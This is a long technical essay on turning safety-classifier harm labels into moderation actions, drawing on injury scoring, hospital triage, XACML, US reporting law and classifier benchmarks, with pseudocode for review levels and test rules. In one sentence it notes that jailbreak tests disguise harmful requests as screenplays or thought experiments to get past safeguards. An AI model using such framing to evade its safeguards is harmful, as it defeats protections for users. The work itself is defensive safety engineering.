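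### The worst injury or all of them

The debate over injuries is closer to the problem of harm labels, because each injury, like each label, is a separate finding with its own grade. Doctors grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical). In *The Injury Severity Score*, Baker, O'Neill and colleagues studied 2,128 people hurt in traffic in Baltimore in 1968 and 1969. Among people whose worst injury was grade 4, the death rate varied tenfold depending on their other injuries. It was 6% for those with at most a minor injury elsewhere and 60% for those with a second grade 4 injury in another part of the body.

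Adding the grades didn't work either. Grades of 4 and 3 have the same sum as grades of 5 and 2, but the two groups of patients died at different rates. Squaring the grades before adding them matched the death rates better. A single grade 5 injury then counts as 25, as do grades 4 and 3 together (16 + 9), and the death rates for those two groups were 22% and 24%. The resulting Injury Severity Score adds the squares of the worst grade in each of the three most badly injured body regions. It explained 49% of the variation in mortality, compared with 25% for the worst injury alone. Counting one injury per region is the same precaution as counting one label per group.

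Much larger datasets later cast doubt on the Injury Severity Score's sum of squares. *A Trauma Mortality Prediction Model Based on the Anatomic Injury Scale* (Osler, Glance and colleagues, 2008) used records of 702,229 American patients and reported that the score did worse than a model based only on the single worst injury. The paper's own model still counts several injuries, but it replaces the experts' grades with a severity measured from the data for each of 1,322 types of injury. It scored 0.901 at distinguishing survivors from the dead, compared with 0.871 for the Injury Severity Score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

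The worst injury alone isn't always the better predictor of death, though. Di Bartolomeo, Ventura and colleagues (2011), in *The counterintuitive effect of multiple injuries in severity scoring*, tested a newer version of the sum, which adds the squared severity scores of the three worst injuries, wherever they are on the body. On 2,488 badly injured Italians, this sum scored 0.755 and the worst injury alone scored 0.729. Adding the number of injuries to the model raised the score to 0.775. Unexpectedly, at the same total, patients with more injuries were less likely to die.

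| Injuries, at a total of 24 to 26 | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 75 | 19 | 25% |
| two | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| three or more | 62 | 2 | 3% |

This compares one grave injury with several moderate ones, and the single grave injury was much deadlier. The groups are small, and the result conflicts with the nearly equal death rates in Baltimore. But it fits an earlier finding by Osler's group, which Di Bartolomeo and colleagues cite, that each further injury should get about half the weight of the worst. They also note that scores based only on the worst injury perform less well as injuries get more severe, which may explain why studies disagree.

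The best rule also depends on the outcome. *Identification and internal validation of models for predicting survival and ICU admission* (Mitchell, Ting and colleagues, 2018) compared two methods on 735,961 hospital admissions in New South Wales, Australia. Each type of injury has a survival rate. One method uses only the patient's lowest rate, and the other multiplies all the patient's rates, so 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.72. The lowest rate was better at predicting death within 90 days (0.922 to 0.917), and the product was better at predicting admission to intensive care (0.856 to 0.841). Both gaps are small. They would make sense if a patient's survival depends mainly on the worst injury, but the care needed depends on all of them.

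A compromise is to keep the sum and add a yes-or-no flag for patients with serious injuries in at least two body regions. *Combining the new injury severity score with an anatomical polytrauma injury variable* (Wong, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2016) found that the combination predicted death better than the sum alone.

### What carries over to harm labels

A pipeline that adds up points for labels needs an override more than a hospital does, even though the Portsmouth result seems to count against overrides. A patient close to death usually has several abnormal signs, so the total alone detected 93.6% of events and the override could add very little. A suicide plan can be one sentence with one label, and if the threshold is above the points for that label, the total will miss it every time.

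The warning about workload does apply here. An override triggered by a single label will repeat all of that label's false alarms, and OpenAI's least reliable label, "harassment/threatening", is one of those that most need an override. The developer can follow the Portsmouth suggestion and use two cutoffs. A threat score of 0.9 might bring in a reviewer immediately, while a score of 0.5 only moves the message up the queue. Adding labels also causes false alarms, since a long list gives the classifier more chances to include a wrong one.

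Other parts of the hospital evidence don't apply to harm labels. It makes sense to add up a patient's vital signs into one risk of death because they all concern one body. But a message's labels may concern several people, in which case their total doesn't measure the risk of any single outcome. Adding is easier to defend when several labels point to the same danger, such as when a user's messages over a week mention self-harm, stolen pills and a fight at home.

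A safety team also has no record of outcomes to check its points against. It could instead use reviewers' decisions to measure how often each combination of labels needed urgent action. Measured weights worked better than experts' grades for injuries, but here they would reproduce the reviewers' mistakes, and the team would learn nothing about messages that no reviewer reads.

Finally, a nurse measures the signs again within hours and can ignore a total that seems wrong. A pipeline may classify a message only once, and it applies whatever rule the developer wrote. That is a reason to prefer a rule whose errors delay a review rather than prevent it.

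The function below follows from this reasoning. It uses the points from the beginning of this section and sets only how soon someone reads the message.

```
function review_level(labels):
    if labels is empty:
        return "no review"

    groups = the labels, grouped by the fact they describe
    points = the highest points in each group, largest first

    if points[0] >= 8:
        return "immediate"
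    if labels include a listed combination:
        return "immediate"

    total = points[0] + half the sum of the other points
    if total >= 5:
        return "same day"
    return "ordinary queue"
```

The suicide plan and the threat to break someone's jaw both get immediate review, whatever other labels they have. The message in which a man insults his former partner and asks about a gun also gets immediate review if the developer has listed "harassment" with "illicit/violent". The long post's labels fall into three groups if "harassment" and "hate" share one, so it gets 6 points (3 + 1.5 + 1.5) and someone reads it the same day. A single insult gets 3 points and stays in the queue.

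In this version, no number of moderate labels can trigger immediate review. The same rule would be a mistake for vital signs, because several mild abnormalities together can mean that a patient is dying. No comparable evidence exists for harm labels, so the limit is a guess. A developer should lift it if reviewers keep finding emergencies among the messages marked "same day".

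## Giving one item several responses

A review level determines how soon someone reads a message, but not what else should happen. The function above returns "immediate" for the invented message, which contains both a threat and a suicide plan. The two need different responses, and blocking the message provides neither.

Blocking works well when the harm comes from people seeing the content, as with a gory picture, but it does little when the content is evidence of a danger somewhere else. Suspending the man's account is a stronger action than blocking one message, but it doesn't get him help. Because actions differ in kind as well as strength, even the strongest one can be an inadequate response.

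### The case for a single action

A pipeline that takes one action per message is easier to predict. With six actions (allow, warn, block, send to a person, offer crisis help, report), it has six possible outcomes. A pipeline that takes exactly one of the first three actions and any combination of the other three has 3 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 24, and the developer has to decide whether each makes sense. A single action is also easier to explain to a user who complains, and there is no second action to undo its effect.

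Speed is a weaker argument for giving each item only one response. A social network has to decide whether to show a post before anyone sees it, but it can notify a reviewer a second later.

In a first-match chain, a false "violence" label can keep the pipeline from acting on a correct "self-harm/intent" label. If every label adds its own actions, the pipeline still acts on the correct label, and the false one only adds a needless warning screen. That is usually better, but not when the needless action is a call to the police, so a person should approve anything that drastic.

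One action per message is still enough for the recipe site, but a service where people write about their own lives will eventually get a message that needs two.

### Returning a set of actions

The alternative is to let each label add actions to a set. Actions are **exclusive** if the pipeline can take only one of them, as with allowing and blocking, and **compatible** if it can take both, as with blocking a message and offering its writer crisis help. This is a possible table for a social network:

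| Label | Display (exclusive) | Other actions (compatible) |
|---|---|---|
| self-harm/intent | no preference | offer crisis help, send to a person |
| harassment/threatening | block | send to a person |
| sexual/minors | block | keep a secure copy, send to a specialist |
| self-harm | warn | offer crisis help |
| harassment | warn | none |
| violence | warn | none |

The severity order settles the display, and all the other actions run:

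```
function respond(labels):
    display = "allow"
    others  = {}               # each action, with the labels behind it

    for each label in labels, most severe first:
        if display is "allow" and table[label] has a display action:
            display = that action
        for each other action in table[label]:
            add label to others[action]

    return display, others
```

For the invented message, the function blocks the text, offers crisis help and sends the message to a reviewer. Two labels trigger crisis help, but the writer sees it only once. Two labels trigger a review, and the function lists both as reasons, so the reviewer knows to look for a threat as well as a suicide plan. Without that list, a reviewer who expected only a suicide plan might deal with that and close the case.

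The severity order can give the wrong display, because it ranks labels by urgency and gravity, not by the need to hide the content. Suppose a service for children blocks "sexual" but only warns about "harassment". Harassment ranks higher in the severity table, so a message with both labels would appear behind a warning instead of being blocked. Choosing the strictest display action avoids this. The two methods agree for the table above, because its display actions never get milder as severity increases. A developer who changes the table should check that this still holds, or use the strictest action for the display and the severity order only for the review queue.

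### How access-control systems do it

Programs that control access to files and records have long separated a yes-or-no decision from the duties that come with it. The standards body OASIS develops XACML, a language for writing access rules, and published a draft of version 4.0 in 2024. Each XACML rule results in "permit" or "deny", and a **combining algorithm** determines the result when rules conflict.

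| XACML algorithm | Result when rules disagree | Counterpart for harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | one "deny" is enough to deny | the strictest display action wins |
| permit-overrides | one "permit" is enough to permit | one label with "allow" gets the message shown |
| first-applicable | the first rule that applies decides | an `if`–`else if` chain |

A decision can also include **obligations**, which the program enforcing it must fulfill, and **advice**, which it may ignore. A hospital's rule might permit a doctor to open a record and oblige the program to log the access. In a safety pipeline, preserving evidence would be an obligation, and suggesting that the user take a break would be advice.

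Copying XACML exactly would bring back the problem of dropped findings. Under deny-overrides, a program can stop at the first "deny" because no later rule can change the result, but then the remaining rules produce no obligations. Version 3.0 also discards an obligation if its rule's result differs from the final decision. If a developer attached crisis help to a rule that permits suicidal messages, and the threat rule denied the message, the man would get no crisis help. A safety pipeline should therefore evaluate every rule and collect all the obligations, whatever the final decision.

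The standard's rule for handling failures doesn't carry over well either. In version 3.0, a program that can't carry out an obligation has to deny access. That makes sense for medical records, because nobody should read one without a log entry. But if the service that displays crisis lines is down, blocking the man's message doesn't give him a number to call. It would be better to send the message to a person or show a stored phone number.

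### Duties that come from the law

The law requires some responses. In the United States, section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. According to PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, the duty begins when a provider has "actual knowledge" of an apparent violation, and the provider must report it as soon as reasonably possible. The duty covers child sexual abuse material, sex trafficking of minors and the enticement of minors. Providers may also report apparent plans to commit abuse material offenses.

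After submitting a completed report, the provider must also preserve its contents for one year, along with reasonably accessible files that give context. It must store them securely and limit which employees can open them. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the period from 90 days, added trafficking and enticement to what providers must report, and increased the fines. The maximum fine for a first knowing and willful failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for those with fewer. The latest amendment listed in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, from December 2025, concerns the data that the National Center passes on to the police and doesn't change providers' duties.

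The label "sexual/minors" doesn't match this reporting duty closely enough to justify filing reports automatically. A short story can get the label without involving any real child. An adult who is persuading a child to meet him may write nothing explicit and never trigger the label, although his messages may be reportable. The law also doesn't specify whether an unreviewed score counts as actual knowledge. Sending flagged items to a trained specialist, who decides whether to report them, fits the law better than reporting every flagged item or only blocking them.

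The law doesn't require providers to scan for such material, but a company that does scan needs a branch that does more than block what it finds. Section 2258A has no equivalent for threats between adults or for suicide plans, so the actions for the invented message depend on the company's own policy and any other laws that apply.

### When actions conflict

Deleting an abuse image can destroy material that the provider has to preserve. The one-year preservation period starts only when the provider submits the report, so a pipeline that erases images on detection could leave the specialist with nothing to review. The same can happen if the pipeline closes the sender's account and another program then erases all data from closed accounts.

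Splitting a broad action into narrower ones resolves many of these conflicts:

| Conflict | Narrower actions |
|---|---|
| delete an item, but preserve it for a report | remove it from view and keep a secure copy |
| close the account of a man who makes threats, but keep offering him help | stop his messages to the target and leave crisis help available |
| end a conversation about suicide, but keep the user in contact | refuse questions about methods and keep a crisis line on the screen |

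Closing the man's account would stop him from threatening his former partner through the service. It would also remove the screen where the pipeline offers him help, and probably the easiest way for a reviewer to reach him. Blocking only his messages to her would give her most of the protection and keep him in contact with the service.

Blocking the threat can leave the former partner unaware of it and unable to take precautions. A reviewer can decide whether someone should warn her, but the labels don't give the pipeline enough information to do so.

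Crisis help can also set off the pipeline's own filter. OpenAI warns that a refusal or other careful reply may trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A chatbot's reply urging someone not to attempt suicide could therefore be labeled "self-harm", and a rule that blocks flagged replies would remove it. Fixed text that the company approved in advance doesn't need to go through the classifier.

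Sending conversations to a human reviewer conflicts with privacy, and choosing narrower actions can't completely remove that conflict. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A pipeline can limit the intrusion by sending only urgent cases and showing only the relevant part of the conversation, but a reviewer who sees less may misjudge what the writer meant.

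### Recording every ground

A pipeline that takes several actions should record the reason for each. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and to send a copy to the European Commission's public database. The database's form requires one main category and allows platforms to add others. The form has separate fields for restrictions on visibility, payments, the service and the account, so one record can contain several restrictions.

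The additional categories are optional, so a platform can report the invented message under a category for threats and leave out self-harm. A researcher who counted main categories would then find one threat and no sign of a suicidal user. If a platform did this for every message with both labels, its figures for self-harm would be too low, and they would omit the messages that most needed two responses. The man would also have trouble appealing, because he could persuade the platform that his words weren't a threat and then learn that it had a second reason for hiding them.

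Crisis help wouldn't appear in the database under any category, because it isn't a restriction. A company that wants to know whether suicidal users got help needs its own log of the full label set, every action, and the labels that led to each action. The function above already returns most of this.

### Labels for content and labels for people

The table of actions can only cover dangers that have a label, and most labels describe text. Egal and Taskin audited 17 sets of categories and found 144 categories with definitions clear enough to classify.

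| What the category describes | Number |
|---|---|
| the content a model produces | 104 |
| what the user intends | 25 |
| the user's own situation, or the effect on the user | 15 |

Of the last 15, 14 come from research frameworks and tests, most of them about children, and the other is OpenAI's self-harm category. None covers harm that another person is doing to the user.

Suppose the former partner writes to a chatbot, "He says he'll kill me tonight." Her message repeats a death threat, so a classifier might label it "violence" or "harassment/threatening". Under the table above, the pipeline would then block her message. If the developer had added an account restriction for threats, it would also restrict her account. The reviewer would presumably notice the mistake, but the victim might have to wait for the review. A developer can reduce the damage by checking who is in danger and who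 is speaking before taking any action against an account.

Egal and Taskin also tested how chatbots respond to messages from children. In August 2026 they sent five invented messages to six chatbots. In one, a child mentioned violence at home while asking for help with homework. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognized abuse when a child wrote about a friend and asked how to keep it secret. The test was small, and the researchers scored the replies themselves, initially agreeing on 24 of 30. But it suggests that chatbots notice an explicit report about someone else more readily than a passing remark about the writer.

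Adding a label for people at risk wouldn't be enough. Children often complain that a parent yelled at them, so a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary remarks. Telling the parents could make things worse if one of them is the abuser. Egal and Taskin therefore don't propose a detector, and argue that how to respond is as much an open problem as how to detect. This means a developer needs to choose the actions for a new label before switching it on.

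### Flagged conversations in court

A lawsuit against OpenAI concerns what a company should do after its classifier repeatedly flags a user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation. They contrast this with requests for copyrighted text, which they say ChatGPT refused automatically. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

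These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the case among several that the court coordinated in February 2026. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July, lawyers expected such suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. The coordinated litigation was still under way in October, when Bernard and Hendrix (2026) described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* four new private suits that were likely to join it. Eight states filed separate suits the same week.

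Whether a flag leads to a response depends heavily on the rule for acting on it. The lawyers allege that 181 of the 377 messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. If those figures are right, a rule that sent only messages scoring above 90% to a person would still have sent 23. They also allege that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. A rule that counted a user's flags over several weeks could have triggered a response to the increase even if no single score had been high.

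The parents want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). One argument for this is that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post quoted in the complaint, so a chatbot that keeps talking may eventually give a dangerous answer. But ending the conversation can leave someone alone in a crisis, and users may learn to avoid the words that end it. To keep the person in contact with help, a pipeline could stop the model from replying but leave a crisis line on the screen and alert a reviewer.

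According to the complaint, Raine's last image showed his preparations but scored 0% for self-harm. OpenAI's self-harm labels cover images, so this would be a wrong score rather than a missing check. A pipeline that chose its actions from the newest item alone would have done nothing, despite hundreds of earlier flags. Some actions therefore need to outlast the message that triggered them. If an earlier flag had opened a case that only a reviewer could close, crisis help would have stayed on the screen whatever the last image scored.

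## Testing and auditing the mapping from labels to actions

A company can choose a sensible action for every label and still respond wrongly because of a misplaced rule, an outdated threshold, or an action that fails without anyone noticing. The classifier's test scores don't reveal these faults because they measure only its output. A developer has to test the rules separately and then check what the whole pipeline did with real messages.

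### Two pipelines with the same accuracy

Suppose two social networks use the same classifier, and each receives the same 1,000 messages:

| Kind of message | Messages | Flagged | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 900 | 18 | nothing |
| insult or gory post | 60 | 54 | blocking |
| threat | 25 | 23 | blocking and a reviewer |
| suicide plan | 15 | 13 | crisis help and a reviewer |

The classifier correctly separates safe from unsafe for 972 messages, so both pipelines have an accuracy of 97.2%.

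One network blocks every flagged message and does nothing else. It under-responds to 46 of the 100 harmful messages: the 10 that the classifier missed and the 36 flagged threats and suicide plans, which needed more than blocking. The other network chooses actions by label. The classifier correctly labels 20 of the 23 flagged threats and 12 of the 13 flagged suicide plans, so this network under-responds to only 14 messages, the 10 that were missed and the 4 that were mislabeled.

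These failures look small as shares of all traffic, at 4.6% and 1.4%. But the first network fails on all 40 messages that suggest someone may be in danger, and the second fails on 8 of them.

### What benchmarks of safety classifiers measure

Published benchmarks mostly measure detection. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 classifiers and general-purpose language models on detection, false alarms, speed and cost. The general-purpose models were told to answer only 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, so they could not name a category. The benchmark reports results separately for each kind of harm, but these show how often a system flagged such prompts, not whether it identified the right kind of harm.

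Even so, the separate results reveal differences that the totals hide:

| System | All harmful prompts flagged | Self-harm prompts flagged | Privacy prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 93.1% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 96.2% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 87.4% | 46.2% |

A company that compared only the totals for Granite Guardian and Ministral would see almost no difference, but Granite Guardian missed 19 of the 100 self-harm prompts and Ministral missed about 4. OpenAI's total is low partly because it has no specific label for some harms, such as invasions of privacy.

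Waibl and colleagues left out replies without a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave a verdict on only 1,124 of 1,400 prompts and flagged 61.9% of the harmful ones among them. If all the missing verdicts were for harmful prompts, a pipeline with the same classifier would catch about 46% of harmful prompts if it let those without a verdict through, and about 71% if it blocked them.

Some evaluations test whether classifiers assign the right label as well as whether they detect harm. Mo and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 and the smallest ShieldGemma model had almost the same accuracy at separating safe from unsafe conversations (67.7% and 68.1%), but their pooled F1 scores for naming categories were 3.6% and 48.5%. Neither model had been trained on those categories, so the gap partly reflects how well each adapted to an unfamiliar list. Wang and colleagues set aside 5,000 items to test whether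 classifiers predict the correct safety level out of five.

None of these three benchmarks tests what a pipeline does with the result. *GLiGuard* (2026) doesn't test this either, even though it describes a classifier that uses fixed rules to combine several predictions into one verdict. The published tests check only whether the final verdict, harmful or harmless, is correct. A developer who wants to know whether a suicidal user gets help has to build their own test.

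### Scoring labels and actions on five messages

The strictest way to score labels is **exact match**, the share of messages for which the classifier returns exactly the correct label set. An output that misses only the "violence/graphic" label scores the same as one that is completely wrong.

**Hierarchical precision** and **hierarchical recall** give partial credit for correct ancestors. Plaud, Labeau and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification*, define them by first adding every missing parent to the labels that the classifier returned. If *Y* is the correct label set and *P* is the returned set with parents added, then

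hierarchical precision = |*P* ∩ *Y*| / |*P*|

hierarchical recall = |*P* ∩ *Y*| / |*Y*|

where |*P* ∩ *Y*| is the number of labels in both sets. Here are five invented messages, using only the four implications that OpenAI's definitions support:

| Message | Correct labels | Returned labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threat to break someone's jaw | harassment, harassment/threatening, violence | harassment, violence | 2/2 | 2/3 |
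| gory story | violence, violence/graphic | violence | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| insult | harassment | harassment, harassment/threatening | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| veiled threat | harassment, harassment/threatening | harassment/threatening | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| suicide plan | self-harm/intent | self-harm/intent | 1/1 | 1/1 |

Only the suicide plan matches exactly, so the exact-match score is 20%. Pooling the counts gives a hierarchical precision of 7/8 and hierarchical recall of 7/9.

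Neither measure reflects the consequences of the mistakes. The missed threat to break someone's jaw gets a higher recall than the missed gore because its correct label set is larger. The veiled threat gets a perfect score only because the scoring adds the missing parent label, which the pipeline's code might not do.

Plaud and colleagues prove that if every returned label set is coherent, hierarchical F1 equals ordinary F1, whether testers pool the counts or average F1 across items. A developer who scores labels after a correct repair can therefore use ordinary F1. Pooling lets common labels dominate the score, so *UkrMeme* (2026), a study of persuasion in Ukrainian memes, also defines a separate F1 for each label. Separate scores are useful for rare labels such as threats and suicide plans.

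To score actions, the developer needs to decide what each message required and how bad each mistake would be. The costs in this table are invented, with 0 for a correct action:

| Required action | Pipeline allows | Pipeline warns | Pipeline sends to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| warn | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| send to a person | 50 | 40 | 0 |

Suppose the two threats and the suicide plan should go to a person, and the insult and the gory story should get a warning. A pipeline that checks for "harassment/threatening" and "self-harm/intent" first, then warns about "harassment" or "violence", makes two mistakes. It gives the threat to break someone's jaw only a warning, which has a penalty of 40, and sends the insult to a person, which has a penalty of 3, for a total of 43. The missing label on the gory story adds no penalty because the action is the same without it.

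If the developer puts the check for threats inside the harassment branch and skips the repair, the pipeline allows the veiled threat. The total rises to 93, while exact match, hierarchical precision and hierarchical recall stay the same.

When a message needs several actions, the developer can assign a penalty to each missing or needless action and add up the penalties. The invented message from the man who threatens his former partner and himself requires blocking, crisis help and a reviewer, so a pipeline that only blocks it receives two penalties.

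The direction of a mistake matters as well as its size. In *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025) constructed two classifiers with the same average F1. The "cautious" classifier tends to choose a more general label than the correct one, and the "aggressive" classifier tends to choose a more specific one. With harm labels, the cautious classifier would label threats as insults, and the aggressive one would label insults as threats. The paper proposes trees with adjustable weights to score such errors, but its simplest measure counts the steps between two labels and so gives both mistakes the same score, whereas the cost table gives one 40 and the other 3.

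### Four tests of the rules

A developer can test the rules without any messages by passing label sets directly to the code. The tests below use the `respond` and `repair` functions from earlier sections to check properties that should hold for every label set.

```
seen = {}

for each label set S that the implications allow:
    before = respond(S)
    add the actions in before to seen

    for each harm label L not in S:
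        after = respond(repair(S with L added))
        check that after's display is at least as strict as before's
        check that after includes all of before's other actions

    for several random orders of S:
        check that the actions are the same as in before

check that seen includes every action

for each faulty result (error, empty or cut-off reply, unknown label):
    check that the pipeline doesn't allow the message by default
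```

**Adding a harm label should never weaken the response.** Even the corrected first-match chain fails this test, because adding the label "harassment/threatening" to a message about a suicide plan removes the crisis help. The `respond` function passes on that message but fails on the children's service described earlier, where adding "harassment" to a sexual message changes the display from a block to a warning. Testing one added label at a time is enough, because if no single addition weakens the response, no series of additions can.

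**Reordering the labels should not change the action.** Suppose a program sorts labels by severity and acts only on the first. Many sorting functions leave tied items in their original order, so if "self-harm/intent" and "harassment/threatening" were tied, the program would act on whichever the classifier listed first. Testing only pairs of labels would miss the faulty sort of incomparable harms described earlier, which goes wrong only with three findings. Thirteen labels form 286 groups of three, and testing all six orders of each group takes 1,716 runs.

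**Every action can be triggered by some input.** In the chain that tests "harassment" before "harassment/threatening", only the unreachable rule sends messages to a person, so no message reaches a reviewer. Checking that every action can be triggered is a weaker test than checking that every rule can be reached, because an unreachable rule goes unnoticed if another rule has the same action. The test should run separately for each type of input. A pipeline may send text about child abuse to a specialist but never send an image without a caption, because OpenAI doesn't check such images for "sexual/minors".

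**An unknown label or an error never leads to "allow" by default.** A chain of if-statements that ends in `else: allow` will allow a message when an error leaves every label marked "not checked", because none of its conditions is true. The pipeline could instead retry the request, hold the message, or send it to a person. During a long outage, a company may decide to let messages through so that people can still ask for help. It should write that as an explicit rule and classify the messages later.

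A pipeline can also apply a valid moderation result to the wrong text. When a developer requests several alternative replies at once, OpenAI returns a separate moderation result for each. Code that always reads the first result might approve the first reply but show another. To test for this, the developer can make only the second reply harmful and check that the pipeline doesn't show it.

### When another label should weaken the response

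Context labels are the main exception to the rule that adding a label never weakens the response. A photograph of a wound might need blocking on a general site but only a warning in a first-aid course, so a label for educational content can reasonably turn the block into a warning. The same applies to labels for counterspeech and news.

A context label shouldn't weaken every action. A student who mentions an essay about suicide and then says he will kill himself tonight still needs help. The developer can list which actions each context label may weaken and test that the others stay the same. Users also have a reason to trigger these labels. The jailbreak tests in *BELLS-O* include harmful requests disguised as screenplays or thought experiments to get past a model's safeguards.

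A harm label can occasionally justify a milder action. For example, "self-harm/intent" can be a reason not to close the account of someone who makes threats. The test will fail in this case, and the developer can record it as an approved exception after checking that the person being threatened is still protected.

### Error rates in hospital triage

A pipeline can pass all four tests and still send too many insults or too few threats to reviewers. The developer therefore also needs to compare the pipeline's actions with the correct action for each message. Hospitals make a similar comparison when they measure **undertriage**, in which staff rate a patient's condition as less urgent than it is, separately from **overtriage**, the opposite error.

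The largest study of this kind covers 5,315,176 visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%.

Five emergency physicians and three nurses had defined both errors by what happened after triage. For example, a patient at level 3 who then needed a critical intervention counted as undertriaged. The group revised its definitions while reviewing more than 400 records, then compared the results with clinicians' judgments on another 200. The two matched in 96% of cases.

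The 3.3% figure understates how often the sickest patients were undertriaged. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients who needed a critical intervention. They assigned too low a level to 60.9% of the most critically ill, most of whom needed lifesaving care within an hour, although most of these undertriaged patients were at level 2. A safety team should likewise divide missed threats by the number of real threats, not by the number of all messages.

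The hospitals used version 4 of the index, which version 5 replaced in 2023, so the figures may not hold for current practice. They also depend on how an emergency is defined. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, combined studies that defined it as death soon after triage or as admission to intensive care. By either measure, the index identified about 82% of critically ill patients. A company should therefore define under-response before comparing one month with another.

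Reducing one error usually increases the other. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* tested two settings of a computer model on Norwegian trauma records:

| Method | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| actual triage | 56.0% | 30.6% |
| model set to limit overtriage | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| model set to limit undertriage | 5.0% | 61.0% |

Reducing undertriage by about 39 points at first added less than 5 points of overtriage, but reducing it by another 12 points added 26. A company that reported only missed threats could get that number to zero by sending every message to a reviewer, so it needs to publish or track both undertriage and overtriage.

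Ranking too many cases as urgent can make the ranking useless. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examined visits by children with mental health or behavioral symptoms. Nurses put 83.5% of the visits at level 2, which the triage index recommends for children who are a danger to themselves or others. The researchers classified 57% of visits as overtriaged and 8% as undertriaged. The overtriage figure may be too high, because a suicidal child with normal vital signs and no need for emergency medication could count as overtriaged. But when most patients have the same level, staff have to choose among them by other means. Reviewers would have to do the same if nearly every message in their queue had rank 1.

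### What a delay costs, and how to avoid it

A later study by the same California group, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), measured what happened to undertriaged patients. The researchers estimated that nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of 5,929 patients with a brain hemorrhage, a torn aorta or a serious heart attack.

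Among patients with a brain hemorrhage who got an order for blood pressure medication, those who were undertriaged waited 33 minutes longer for it. For a torn aorta, the order for a similar drug came almost 18 minutes later. But for heart attacks, the wait for a heart tracing, the main diagnostic test, differed by less than a minute. All the hospitals had a protocol for triage nurses to arrange this test rapidly, so it didn't depend on the patient's triage level.

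The same design would make sense in a safety pipeline. If the "self-harm/intent" label triggers crisis help directly, a mistake in the severity order won't delay that help, even if it delays the reviewer.

The study also shows why an audit needs checking. Two doctors reviewed a sample of records and agreed with the computer's classification for over 95% of patients it had labeled undertriaged or correctly triaged, but for fewer than half of those it had labeled overtriaged. Many of the patients labeled overtriaged had passed quickly through the emergency department to treatment elsewhere, so their emergency records showed little care and the computer classified them as not urgent. In a safety team's records, a case may similarly have been closed without action because someone else had already stepped in.

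### Auditing what the pipeline did

A company that reviews only flagged messages can measure how often it over-responds but won't find the harm its classifier missed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a check for both kinds of error on the social network Bluesky. Its researchers labeled posts by hand and judged 83.7% of the moderated posts and 2.7% of a random sample to be unsafe.

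Random samples contain few examples of rare harms. At the rate of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic, 10,000 messages would include about four cases. A company can sample more heavily from messages that scored just below a threshold, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate. It still needs some randomly chosen messages, because a classifier can give a dangerous message a score of 0.

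Bad outcomes deserve a separate review. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine advises hospitals to audit high-risk outcomes and cases where a patient deteriorates before seeing a doctor. For a safety team, the closest equivalents are successful appeals, reports from victims, and cases where a flagged user later dies or hurts someone. For each one, the team can check whether the classifier, the rules or the reviewer failed.

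Safety teams also need to compare error rates across groups. The 2023 California study found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients after adjustment for other factors. The same rank can also carry different risks for different groups. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, found that among patients aged 80 and over, the risk of death or intensive care was 1.96 times what the same triage levels implied for adults under 65. A safety team could check whether messages from minors need urgent action more often than messages from adults at the same rank.

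The Australasian triage guidelines require staff to reassess a patient if his condition changes or relevant information arrives, and to notify the senior doctor immediately if he has deteriorated and needs a more urgent category. A pipeline should likewise reconsider an open case when the user sends another message, someone reports him, or a reviewer learns that he has a weapon. The new rank should apply to the whole case, not just the latest message.

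### What to log

An auditor can trace a mistake only if the pipeline recorded each step. The categories and scores that OpenAI recommends logging cover only the classifier's part. For the invented message, a fuller record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| message ID, time and type of input | text only |
| classifier, its version if known, and any errors | no errors |
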